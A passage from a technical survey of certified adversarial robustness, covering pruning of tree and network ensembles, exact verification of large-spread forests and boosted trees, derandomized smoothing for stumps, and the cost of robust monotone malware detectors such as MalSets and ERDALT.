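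PINE fits a simple probability model to the data and uses it to score each input, with less likely inputs scoring higher. It sets a threshold using the scores of held-out calibration inputs. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.2, for example, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. A new input drawn from the same distribution scores below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. PINE then prunes the ensemble as FIPE does, except that its oracle searches only inputs that score below the threshold.

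The original and pruned ensembles agree on a new input with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs and that the oracle finishes its search. If the search runs out of time without finding a disagreement, one may still exist.

Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on 12 datasets, using ensembles of 30 trees. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.8 increased the average share of trees removed from 44.6% to 67.8%, while agreement on test inputs fell only from 99.96% to 99.15%. On a diabetes dataset, FIPE removed 17% of the trees and PINE 23% to 55%. PINE works less well with deeper trees. At α = 0.8, the average share removed fell from 67% at depth two to 34% at depth five, where PINE removed almost nothing on half of the datasets.

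High agreement on test inputs doesn't guarantee that the original certificates hold for the pruned ensemble, because an attacker can choose an altered input outside the calibrated region. Suppose the region covers packet counts up to 20, and the original ensemble labels every count up to 25 "malicious". At a count of 18, the original ensemble's label is certified for changes of up to 7. The pruned ensemble has to agree with the original only up to 20, so its certificate covers changes of up to 2. In general, the pruned ensemble's certified radius is the smaller of the original radius and the distance to the edge of the region.

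At α = 0.8, only about a fifth of test inputs lie inside the region. The rest would need new proofs, even though nearly all of those inputs keep their labels without an attack.

*PACE* (Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the requirement in another way, by optionally ignoring inputs on which the original ensemble's leading label is ahead by no more than a chosen margin η. The method also trains new trees before pruning so that it has more trees to select from. On FICO, a credit-application dataset, raising η from 0 to 0.1 reduced the pruned ensemble from 58 trees to 3.

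If η is the only relaxation, a certificate survives pruning as long as the original ensemble's margin stays above η everywhere within the attacker's limit. For example, if an attack could reduce the margin from 0.30 to 0.05, the original ensemble would keep its label, but with η = 0.1 the pruned ensemble might give a different one.

### When labels may change

FIPE, PINE and PACE work on ensembles of trees. For an ensemble of networks, an exact oracle would have to compare two large ensembles over many inputs, and this would probably be at least as slow as the whole-ensemble queries that timed out. A defender can still sometimes carry certificates over to the smaller ensemble by bounding how much the removed members affected the output.

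Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of k members, each between 0 and 1, and the defender removes m members. The removed members contributed at most m/k to the ensemble's margin. If the original proof showed that the margin stays above m/k everywhere within the attacker's limit, the remaining members still favour the same label and the certificate remains valid. Under this condition, removing one of five members requires a proven margin above 0.2, while removing one of 50 requires a margin above only 0.02.

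*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) contains a similar theorem for removing parts of a single network. If pruning changes no class score by more than τ anywhere within the perturbation limit, a certified margin above 2τ for either the pruned or the original network also certifies the other.

For smoothed classifiers, the effect of removing members on the certificate depends on how often the old and new base classifiers disagree under noise. If they disagree on at most 2% of noisy copies, p_A can fall by at most 0.02. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.95, the certified radius then shrinks from 0.82 to 0.74 at worst. In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse the original classifier's certificates to certify a modified one with few new samples, up to 4.1 times faster than certifying it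 from scratch.

### Why the chosen subset needs fresh test data

A defender who compares many subsets on the same validation data will tend to pick one whose measured accuracy is too high by chance. Suppose all 252 ensembles of five have a true certified accuracy of 60%. With 200 validation inputs, each measured figure is typically off by about 3.5 points. If these errors were independent, the highest measured figure would be about 70%. Real subsets share members, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but a subset that only just meets the target on validation data may well miss it on new inputs.

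The certificates are still valid because each is a proof about a particular input. The bias affects the estimate of how many future inputs the ensemble will label correctly and certify.

The simplest solution is to measure the chosen subset once on data not used for training or selection. With 200 such inputs, a 95% lower bound on certified accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the measured value. A bound that holds for all 252 subsets at once, and so accounts for the selection, is about 12 points below it.

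Yajima and Matsui compare two ways of choosing α for PINE to reach 95% agreement with the original ensemble, using separate data for selection and testing. The first takes the largest α that meets the target on the selection data. It removed 70.8% of trees, with 98.8% agreement on the test data. The second requires a confidence bound, adjusted for the number of candidates, to meet the target. It removed 57.2% of trees, with 99.7% agreement.

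### Removing weights inside one network

Weight pruning removes connections or units inside a single network, so it doesn't change how many models vote. It can make certification easier because a network with fewer connections often has tighter bounds on its outputs. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) repeatedly pruned a CIFAR-10 network and retrained it with a method designed for certification. At an L-infinity limit of 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 43.0% to 51.2% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 62.2%. With adversarial training instead, certified accuracy rose from 1.5% to 26.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 56.9%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the best pruning level was chosen on the same 200 test images used to measure them. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025)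 found that removing 50% to 70% of the weights from a stronger network reduced its certified accuracy from 62.8% to between 54.9% and 58.1%, and its clean accuracy from 79.2% to between 71.6% and 78.1%. When they trained the network to perform well at several levels of pruning, it had 79.3% clean accuracy and 64.7% certified accuracy with 70% of its weights removed.

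## Pruning tree ensembles so that robustness can be verified

FIPE, PINE and PACE produce smaller tree ensembles, but these can still be too hard to certify exactly. Pruning can also address this problem directly by building an ensemble whose trees a verifier can check one at a time.

### Why one tree is easy to verify

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box, which is a range of values for every feature. Suppose a leaf labelled "harmless" covers packet counts above 12 and durations of at most 5 seconds, and a malicious input has a count of 10 and a duration of 6. To reach that leaf, the attacker must raise the count by just over 2 and cut the duration by 1. The size of this change is about 3 in L1, 2.2 in L2 and 2 in L-infinity.

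The smallest such distance to any leaf with a wrong label is the exact distance to the nearest input the tree misclassifies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that, under the L-infinity norm, one pass through the tree finds this distance in time proportional to the number of nodes. Calzavara and colleagues extended the single pass to other norms in their 2023 work on verifiable learning.

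### Why an ensemble is hard

To fool an ensemble, an attacker needs a single input that reaches wrong leaves in enough trees, which means it must lie in all of those leaves' boxes. A verifier may therefore have to consider combinations of leaves. With 100 trees of 16 leaves each, there are more than 10¹²⁰ combinations, although many contain boxes that don't overlap. Chen and colleagues proved that exact verification takes polynomial time if either the number of trees or the number of features is small and fixed, but realistic ensembles often have many of both.

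In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a proposed attack can be checked quickly. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a set, where each clause has a form such as "A or not B or C".

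The proof turns each clause into a small tree whose features are the variables. With 13 clauses, each tree gives a score of −13 when its clause is false and +1 when it is true. One false clause makes the total negative, so the total is positive only if all 13 clauses are true. A fast method for finding an input with a positive score would therefore also solve 3-SAT. The argument doesn't depend on the norm, because finding such an input is hard even with no limit on its distance.

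For stumps, which are trees with a single threshold question, the difficulty of exact verification depends on the norm. An L-infinity attacker can change every feature by the full limit, so the verifier can find the worst change to each feature separately. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to verify T stumps exactly in time that grows as T log T. Under L1 or L2, a larger change to one feature leaves less for the others. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification under these norms is NP-complete even for stumps.

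These results describe the worst case, but general verifiers succeed on many real inputs. For a boosted ensemble of 200 trees trained for robustness, Chen and colleagues certified 78% of MNIST images at an L-infinity limit of 0.2. Their method can miss some robust inputs, but it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for an exact method.

### The large-spread condition

In an earlier example, an attacker could fool each of three trees separately but never two at once. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this complication by keeping the thresholds of different trees far apart. An ensemble is large-spread for an attacker with limit k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart. Thresholds within one tree can be any distance apart.

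Suppose an attacker can change a feature by at most 2, and three trees test that feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17. If the feature's value is 11, the attacker can move it anywhere from 9 to 13. Subtracting 2 crosses the threshold at 10 and may fool the first tree, while adding 2 crosses the threshold at 12 and may fool the second. The two changes cancel out if combined, so together they fool neither tree.

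The thresholds at 12 and 17 can't conflict in this way because they are 5 apart, which is more than twice the limit. The attacker can cross only the threshold at 12 from a value of 14, only the one at 17 from 16, and neither from 15.

In a large-spread ensemble, the smallest attacks on different trees therefore always change different features. The attacker can combine them without one undoing another, as long as the combined change stays within the limit.

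### The verification algorithm

For an ensemble of m trees that decides by majority vote, with m odd, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Check that the ensemble labels the unaltered input correctly.
2. Search each tree for leaves with the wrong label that the attacker can reach within the limit, and record the size of the smallest change that reaches one. If the tree is already wrong, this size is zero.
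3. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have such a leaf, certify the input, because the attacker can't fool a majority.
4. Otherwise, sort the recorded sizes, take the smallest (m + 1)/2 and combine them. Certify the input if the combined size exceeds the limit.

Because no two attacks change the same feature, the algorithm can compute their combined size from their individual sizes alone. It adds the sizes under L1, takes the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and takes the largest under L-infinity.

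Suppose the limit is 1.0 and five trees all label an input correctly. Four of them can be fooled by changes of size 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, each to a single feature, and the fifth can't be fooled within the limit. The attacker must fool three trees, so the smallest attack combines the first three changes. Its size is 1.3 in L1, 0.78 in L2 and 0.6 in L-infinity. The input is therefore certified against the L1 attacker but not against the other two.

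The answer is exact for every norm, so if the algorithm does not certify a correctly labelled input, a successful attack exists. The running time is O(N + m log m), where N is the number of nodes in the whole ensemble. The first term comes from searching the trees and the second from sorting.

### Why removing trees was not enough

One way to build a large-spread ensemble is to train an ordinary forest and keep a set of trees that meets the condition. Calzavara and colleagues proved that finding such a set of a given size is NP-hard, by showing that it is at least as hard as finding a group of people in a social network who all know each other. In the proof, each person becomes a tree, and two trees share a feature and threshold exactly when the two people don't know each other. A large-spread set of trees then corresponds to a group of mutual acquaintances.

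A fast approximate search might get around this, but a more serious problem was that every pair of trees broke the condition in ordinary random forests trained on Calzavara and colleagues' datasets. Pruning alone would therefore have left a single tree. They attribute this to many trees using the same few important features, often with the same thresholds.

Their training algorithm therefore also changes the trees it keeps:

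1. Train a random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and start the new ensemble with one of them, chosen at random.
2. From the remaining trees, pick the one with the fewest features that clash with the new ensemble.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, draw a random amount, lower the smaller threshold by it and raise the larger one by the same amount. Repeat until no clashes remain or the permitted number of rounds runs out.
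4. Keep the tree if the repair succeeded and discard it otherwise. Return to step 2 until the ensemble is large enough or no trees are left.

Step 3 can need several rounds because fixing one clash can cause another. With thresholds at 10, 12 and 17 and a limit of 2, shifting the first two by 2 each puts them at 8 and 14, which leaves 14 too close to 17. Shifting those two by 1 each gives 8, 13 and 18, which are all more than 4 apart.

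The original thresholds were chosen to separate the training data well, and the leaves keep their old labels when the thresholds move. A large shift can therefore make a tree less accurate. The algorithm can also fail to produce an ensemble of the required size.

### Separate groups of features

Larger ensembles have more thresholds to keep apart. To make this easier, the method of Calzavara and colleagues can divide the features into groups, train a smaller large-spread ensemble on each group and merge the results. For example, four groups with 25 trees each give an ensemble of 100. Trees from different groups share no features, so their thresholds don't need to be kept apart.

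Like Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partitioning, this method may reduce accuracy. In a search over one to six groups, a single group gave the best balance of accuracy and robustness in 18 of 24 settings. The six exceptions were all ensembles of 101 trees, where avoiding clashes is hardest.

Training took less than 150 seconds for ensembles of up to 75 trees. With 101 trees and the largest limit, it took 137 seconds on MNIST but 1,835 seconds on a dataset of spam web pages, where many useful thresholds lie close together.

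### Verification times

Calzavara and colleagues tested their verifier, CARVE, on MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6, using 101 trees and an L-infinity limit of 0.015. CARVE verified the large-spread forest on the whole test set in 129 seconds, without failures, using 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, a verifier for general tree ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed on 190 images, with a limit of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image. In another test that allowed ten minutes per image, SILVA left 166 images unresolved.

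The 190 failures leave the ordinary forest's certified accuracy uncertain by about five percentage points. The 112-fold difference in time is between two verifiers run on two different forests, so it measures the benefit of the whole approach, not of CARVE alone. The large-spread forest matched the ordinary one's 99% clean accuracy here, though it lost more accuracy on malware and spam.

### Boosted trees

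Majority voting gives every tree equal weight, so the attacker's choice is simple. In a boosted ensemble, each tree contributes a score, so the attacker has to consider both how much the input must change to alter a tree's score and how much the total would change. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues give an example in which a tree's score for an input is 0.2. Changing one feature by 5 would raise the score to 0.8, while changing another by 1 would raise it to 0.3.

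The verifier chooses at most one leaf in each tree to maximize the total change in score while keeping the combined perturbation of the input within the limit. If even this change leaves the total score on the correct side of the decision threshold, the input is certified.

Under an L-infinity limit, attacking one tree doesn't restrict attacks on the others, so the verifier can pick the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and add up the changes in score, in time proportional to the number of nodes. Under L1 or L2, all the attacks count toward the same limit. Suppose the L1 limit is 6, one attack changes the score by 0.6 and uses 5, and two others each change it by 0.4 and use 3. The first attack leaves too little for either of the others, so the best choice is to combine the two smaller ones, which changes the score by 0.8.

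Calzavara and colleagues proved that verification with a shared budget is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. The proof for L1 uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Each number becomes a stump that the attacker can switch on, which adds the number to the score and uses up slightly less than that much of the budget. If the score needed and the budget both equal the target, an attack succeeds only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly the target.

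Their algorithm for these norms resembles a standard solution to the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items within a weight limit. It divides the budget into small whole-number steps and fills a table with a row for each tree and a column for each budget. Each cell holds the largest change in score that the attacker can get from the trees up to that row within that budget. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial because its running time depends on the number of budget steps as well as the size of the ensemble. Each extra decimal place of precision makes the table ten times as wide. Rounding down the amount of budget each change uses, and rounding up the total budget, keeps the certificates valid, though some robust inputs may then fail to get one.

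The hardness theorem also includes L0, but this part appears to be mistaken. An L0 budget is a number of features, so the table never needs more columns than the ensemble has features. Filling it in therefore takes polynomial time, so the L0 problem can't be NP-hard unless P = NP.

### Accuracy of large-spread boosting

A large-spread boosted ensemble can be trained without pruning or shifting thresholds. Whenever a tree uses a threshold, the training program prevents later trees from using thresholds too close to it on the same feature. Boosting can partly make up for the missing thresholds, since later trees correct the errors of earlier ones.

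The table compares ordinary and large-spread boosted ensembles at the largest limit tested for each norm. The clothing images come from Fashion-MNIST. The verifiers for ordinary ensembles had ten seconds per input, and a range means that they ran out of time on some inputs.

| Data and limit | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, large-spread | Certified accuracy, ordinary | Certified accuracy, large-spread |
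|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, L-infinity 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Digits, L-infinity 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Web spam, L-infinity 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |
| Clothing, 3 features | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| Digits, 3 features | 99% | 99% | 23–65% | 96% |
| Web spam, 3 features | 99% | 96% | unknown | 79% |
| Clothing, L1 0.15 | 97% | 96% | 72% | 66% |
| Digits, L1 0.15 | 99% | 99% | 80–88% | 84% |
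| Web spam, L1 0.004 | 99% | 96% | unknown | 89% |

The L-infinity certificates did not reduce clean accuracy here. The losses of up to three points under the other norms probably come from a stricter spacing condition. An L0 attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no two trees may share a feature. On the web spam data, the L1 limit is also five times the L-infinity limit, so thresholds must be five times as far apart. Large spread doesn't always increase robustness, as the clothing results under L1 show. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such cases to the large-spread ensemble being noticeably smaller than the ordinary one.

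Boosting also does much better than the earlier pruned forests on web spam. With 101 trees in each ensemble and an L-infinity limit of 0.0006, boosting reaches 97% clean accuracy and 96% certified accuracy, compared with 85% and 82% for the pruned forests.

The new verifier is sometimes much faster than SILVA and sometimes slower. On 500 clothing images at the largest L-infinity limit, it took 4 seconds, while SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary boosted ensemble of the same size. On digits at a limit of 0.01, SILVA took 1 second and the new verifier took 13. An NP-complete problem can be easy in particular cases, and Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation of why this case is easy.

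On two datasets of Twitter spam, they also verified limits on how far an attacker could change the ensemble's score, for example by setting one easily altered feature to any value. Every test input passed, and each check of a full test set took at most 12 seconds. Clean accuracy was at most two points below that of ordinary boosting.

### Smoothing stumps without sampling

Large-spread ensembles use no noise. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) keeps the noise but calculates its effect exactly, without random sampling. This works for stumps because each stump uses only one feature.

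They first add up all the stumps that use the same feature. The resulting score depends only on that feature and is constant between consecutive thresholds. The cumulative normal distribution gives the exact probability that the noisy feature falls in each interval. The noise is independent across features, so the features' scores are independent too.

The procedure then adds one feature at a time to the distribution of the total score. Suppose three features have one stump each, and each stump scores either 1 or 0. Under noise, the three stumps score 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The ensemble predicts class 1 if the average score is above one half, which requires a total of at least 2.

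| Features included | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.260 | 0.720 | – |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

The probability of class 1 is 0.398 + 0.504 = 0.902. With σ = 0.5, the usual formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a certified radius of 0.65. The certificate is deterministic, and the procedure never abstains for lack of samples. Real stumps can have any score between 0 and 1, so Horváth and colleagues round the scores to a grid, typically of 100 values, to keep the number of possible totals manageable. The calculation is exact for the rounded ensemble. Replacing Gaussian noise with uniform noise gives L1 certificates in the same way.

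Training also uses exact probabilities. A stump's score on each side of its threshold is the share of noisy training inputs on that side that belong to class 1. On a breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, this method certified 86% of cases at radius 0.5, compared with 75% for training on random noisy samples and 26% for training on clean data. Two boosting methods then focus on inputs that the ensemble can't yet certify.

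The table compares the boosted version with the approximate verification method from *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Data and L2 radius | Earlier method | Exact smoothing | Clean accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.7 | 60.6% (91.2%) | 82.5% (100%) | 99.3% |
| Shoes, 0.4 | 51.5% (75.5%) | 84.5% (91.0%) | 95.0% |
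| Digits 1 and 5, 0.8 | 63.4% (95.6%) | 96.3% (99.2%) | 99.1% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.8 | 23.0% (86.3%) | 89.6% (96.3%) | 96.0% |

Clean accuracy is lower than with ordinary training only on the shoe images. But all four tasks have just two classes, and most are easy enough for stumps to reach at least 96% accuracy without any defence. The comparison also combines a new classifier, new training and a new proof, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

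Comparing exact calculation with sampling isolates the effect of the proof method. On digits 1 and 5, exact calculation increased the average certified radius by 33% over sampling with 100,000 noisy copies, because it removes the limit that sampling puts on the radius. The exact calculation took less than a thousandth of a second per image.

Horváth and colleagues can also certify inputs that mix numbers with categories, such as a person's age and occupation. They add noise only to the numbers. For the categories, they find the changes that would lower the correct class's score most and shift the score distribution by that amount. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the classifier had 77.5% clean accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 was 68.1% with the categories intact and 53.9% if the attacker could also change one of them. A classifier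 that ignored the categories had a certified accuracy of only 42.4% at the same radius, so using the categories improved robustness even when an attacker could change one.

The method extends to single decision trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of them. Deeper trees combine several features, so two trees that share a feature no longer have independent scores under noise. Stump ensembles avoid this problem by adding up a separate score for each feature, but they can't learn patterns in which two features matter only in combination.

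## What certified robustness and pruning cost in detection quality

Calzavara and colleagues tested their pruned random forests on two security tasks as well as on images. REWEMA contains 6,271 programs, half of them malicious, and Webspam contains 350,000 web pages, split 70 to 30 between the two classes. Each cell below gives the figure for an ordinary forest, then for a large-spread forest of the same size, whose trees keep their thresholds far apart. The attacker's limit is measured in the L-infinity norm. A range means the verifier for ordinary forests exceeded its limit of one second per input on some inputs.

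| Data and limit | 25 trees, clean | 25 trees, certified | 101 trees, clean | 101 trees, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0.005 | 93% → 92% | 90% → 90% | 96% → 96% | 91% → 93% |
| Clothing, 0.010 | 93% → 92% | 86% → 87% | 96% → 94% | 79% → 91% |
| Clothing, 0.015 | 93% → 91% | 60% → 88% | 96% → 92% | 50–52% → 89% |
| Digits, 0.005 | 97% → 97% | 90% → 96% | 99% → 99% | 94% → 97% |
| Digits, 0.010 | 97% → 97% | 72% → 90% | 99% → 99% | 75–79% → 97% |
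| Digits, 0.015 | 97% → 97% | 64% → 83% | 99% → 99% | 62–72% → 94% |
| REWEMA malware, 0.005 | 88% → 88% | 85% → 87% | 98% → 89% | 88% → 89% |
| REWEMA malware, 0.010 | 88% → 88% | 83% → 87% | 98% → 89% | 86% → 88% |
| REWEMA malware, 0.015 | 88% → 88% | 83% → 85% | 98% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Webspam, 0.0002 | 90% → 90% | 83% → 87% | 94% → 91% | 88% → 90% |
| Webspam, 0.0004 | 90% → 89% | 80% → 86% | 94% → 89% | 85% → 86% |
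| Webspam, 0.0006 | 90% → 89% | 78% → 85% | 94% → 85% | 81% → 82% |

The trade-off is favorable on images (MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing). With 101 trees and the largest limit, certified accuracy on clothing rises by at least 37 points while clean accuracy falls by four. On digits, certified accuracy rises by at least 22 points with no loss of clean accuracy. On malware, the large forest loses nine points of clean accuracy and gains one point of certified accuracy at the smallest limit. At the largest limit, it loses ten points of clean accuracy and gains ten points of certified accuracy. On spam at 0.0006, it loses nine points of clean accuracy and gains one point of certified accuracy.

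The forests of 25 trees lose at most two points anywhere, but on malware this is partly because the ordinary small forest started much lower than the ordinary big one, at 88% against 98%. The large-spread condition removes nearly all the benefit of using more and deeper trees. Under that condition, the small forest is better than the big one on both measures on spam at 0.0006.

Easier verification does little to justify the loss here either. The verifier for ordinary forests left no visible uncertainty on malware or spam, even when limited to one second per input. Pruning noticeably helped verification only on the images, where clean accuracy hardly fell.

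### Why malware and spam lose more

To explain the difference, Calzavara and colleagues measured how much each forest's accuracy depends on each feature. On REWEMA, the ordinary forest relies heavily on a few numerical features. The large-spread forest relies less on these and more on features that take only a few values, such as categories. On Webspam, both forests favour numerical features with many distinct values, but the ordinary forest also uses features whose values are mostly near zero, where thresholds are hard to keep apart.

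This would also explain the gain in robustness, because an attacker has to make a larger change to cross a threshold when a feature's values are widely scattered. It also fits the finding that certified accuracy on malware and spam is almost the same under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. But the explanation comes from comparing finished forests, and other causes may contribute. For example, all the 101-tree forests on Webspam used five or six separate groups of features, so each tree had only a fraction of the features to learn from.

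The loss in clean accuracy also depends on tuning. Calzavara and colleagues chose the training settings with the best average of clean and certified accuracy on validation data. A company that cares more about clean accuracy might choose other settings and lose less of it. The training method makes a large difference too, since the group's later boosted ensembles lost much less clean accuracy on Webspam.

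### What accuracy hides

Accuracy combines two kinds of error that matter very differently to a security team. The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that a detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. On a balanced dataset such as REWEMA, a ten-point drop in accuracy could come from a 20-point drop in the detection rate, a 20-point rise in the false alarm rate, or some mixture of the two.

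Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, and the ordinary forest correctly classifies 98% of each class. The table shows the two extreme ways accuracy on balanced data could fall to 88%.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 98% | 2% | 20 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
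| Loss all on malicious files | 78% | 2% | 220 | 19,980 | 3.8% |
| Loss all on harmless files | 98% | 22% | 20 | 219,780 | 0.4% |

The first kind of loss lets through 200 more malicious files. The second adds about 200,000 false alarms, which would probably make the detector unusable. Calzavara and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell where the large-spread forests fall between these extremes. On Webspam, which has a 70 to 30 split, a nine-point loss could come from a 30-point drop in accuracy on the smaller class alone or a 13-point drop on the larger class alone.

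Certified accuracy has the same problem. It requires that no alteration can make a malicious file look harmless or a harmless file look malicious, but malware authors mostly want the first. The certified detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate would be more useful.

### Large-spread forests on yes-or-no features

In *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro tested a large-spread forest on a harder problem, using 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance over the 30 months to December 2024. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a call to a system function.

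A tree can split a yes-or-no feature in only one way, so two trees that use the same feature always have clashing thresholds. A large-spread forest must therefore give every tree its own features. With 10,000 features and the published size of 101 trees, each tree gets about 99. Every forest of this size that Herzog and colleagues tried had an F1 score of zero, meaning it correctly flagged no malicious apps. Most trees probably had too little information to outweigh the fact that nine in ten apps are harmless.

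F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alerts that are real, so it is low when either is low. Herzog and colleagues chose 11 much deeper trees, which had an F1 of 24.2%, compared with 38.3% for an ordinary random forest.

They then attacked both forests by grafting pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. The attacker knew the model, picked the piece that lowered its score most at each step, and could add up to 100 pieces. Every malicious app that either forest had flagged then evaded detection by that forest. This doesn't contradict the large-spread proof, because adding a feature changes its value from 0 to 1, and Herzog and colleagues had built the forest for changes of up to 0.5. But the loss of 14 points gave no protection against the attack that matters most for these features.

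### The cost of monotone detectors

A monotone detector is a better match for this attacker. Adding features to a sample never lowers its maliciousness score, so any malicious app the detector flags stays flagged, however much harmless code the attacker adds. The certified detection rate against additions therefore equals the ordinary detection rate, and individual inputs don't need to be verified. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who removes or disguises malicious features.

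The drawback of a monotone detector is that harmless features can't lower an app's score. An app that sends text messages could be malware or an ordinary messaging app. A contact list and chat screens would suggest a messaging app, but the detector can't count them in the app's favour. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app.

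Earlier work had already found a substantial cost. Herzog and colleagues recount that Incer and colleagues saw the detection rate drop by about 13% when they made boosted trees monotone for Windows programs in 2018. On the Android apps, the cost in F1 was much larger for some models:

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
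| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| Set model, 10,000 features | 42.9% | 35.0% | 18% |
| Set model, all features (MalSets) | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

The attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of the malware that the ordinary versions flagged and on none that the monotone versions flagged. When Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of the neural network monotone, F1 fell to 17.5%, and the attack still always succeeded because added features could lower that layer's inputs.

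### How MalSets reduces it

Their own detector, MalSets, treats an app as a set of features and scores it in four steps:

1. A fixed text encoder turns the name of each feature into a list of 3,072 numbers. This works even for names that first appeared after training.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest number that any of the app's features produced.
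4. A weighted sum of these 200 maxima, with no negative weights, gives the maliciousness score.

In an ordinary linear detector, a permission to send texts might add 3 to the score, and each of many harmless features might subtract 0.5. Adding seven harmless features would then outweigh the permission. In MalSets, a new feature leaves the numbers for the existing features unchanged, so each maximum either stays the same or rises. Only the weights in the last step need a constraint, and the small network can have any complexity.

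The text encoder addresses a separate weakness of older detectors, their fixed lists of features. In the test period, 85% of the distinct feature names had never occurred in the training year, so a detector with a fixed list ignores them. A fixed list also worsens the problem of overlapping features. Herzog and colleagues estimate that a monotone detector using 10,000 features could not separate 32% of malware from a harmless app containing the same features. The share falls to 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with all of them.

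However, the open-ended list accounts for only part of the improvement. Without a text encoder, the monotone set model already had an F1 of 36.9% with the same 10,000 features as the older detectors. With 100,000 features, it reached 40.5%, slightly more than MalSets, though its confidence scores were less reliable. Replacing the maximum with a sum lowered F1 by only 2.1 points, so taking the maximum isn't the main cause either. The rest of the gain over the monotone neural network must come from the network that processes each feature and from better training.

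Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets loses the smallest share of its detection quality when made robust. Their own set model with 10,000 features loses a smaller share, so the claim is true only in comparison with the three older types of detector. In absolute terms, the linear model loses 7 points and MalSets loses 10. The stronger argument for MalSets is that it starts from a much better detector and ends 14.5 points above the best older monotone detector.

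MalSets' 10-point loss in F1 makes the ordinary set model the better choice if few attackers disguise their malware. When every malicious app was disguised and the disguised apps entered the monthly retraining, the ordinary model's F1 fell from 48.1% to between 30% and 37%, depending on how far the attacker went, while MalSets stayed at 38.4%.

### Windows malware and ERDALT

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tried two approaches on Windows programs. For the first, they chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code would find hard to reduce, such as the number of sections in a file or the number of functions it imports. A monotone detector on these features is certified against alterations of any size, as long as the attacker can't reduce any of them.

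The second approach, ERDALT, starts from several thousand standard features and uses 1,033 examples of altered malware to learn which combinations of them an attacker can't reduce. For example, if an attacker replaces calls to one Windows function with calls to an equivalent one, the first count falls and the second rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT trains a first layer to find such combinations and puts a monotone network on top. It would be provably robust if the examples covered every change an attacker can make and the first layer handled them all correctly. But an attacker may find new changes, so Gimenez and colleagues claim only empirical robustness.

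Eight methods were used to attack 200 correctly flagged malicious programs. Clean performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Malware that withstood the attacks | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | standard | 97.5% | 75.0% | no |
| Ordinary network | standard | 91.6% | 82.0% | no |
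| ERDALT | standard | 93.0% | 96.0% | no |
| Ordinary boosted trees | chosen 40 | 92.3% | 99.0% | no |
| Monotone boosted trees | chosen 40 | 76.2% | 100% | yes |
| Ordinary network | chosen 40 | 89.9% | 100% | no |
| Monotone network | chosen 40 | 69.0% | 100% | yes |

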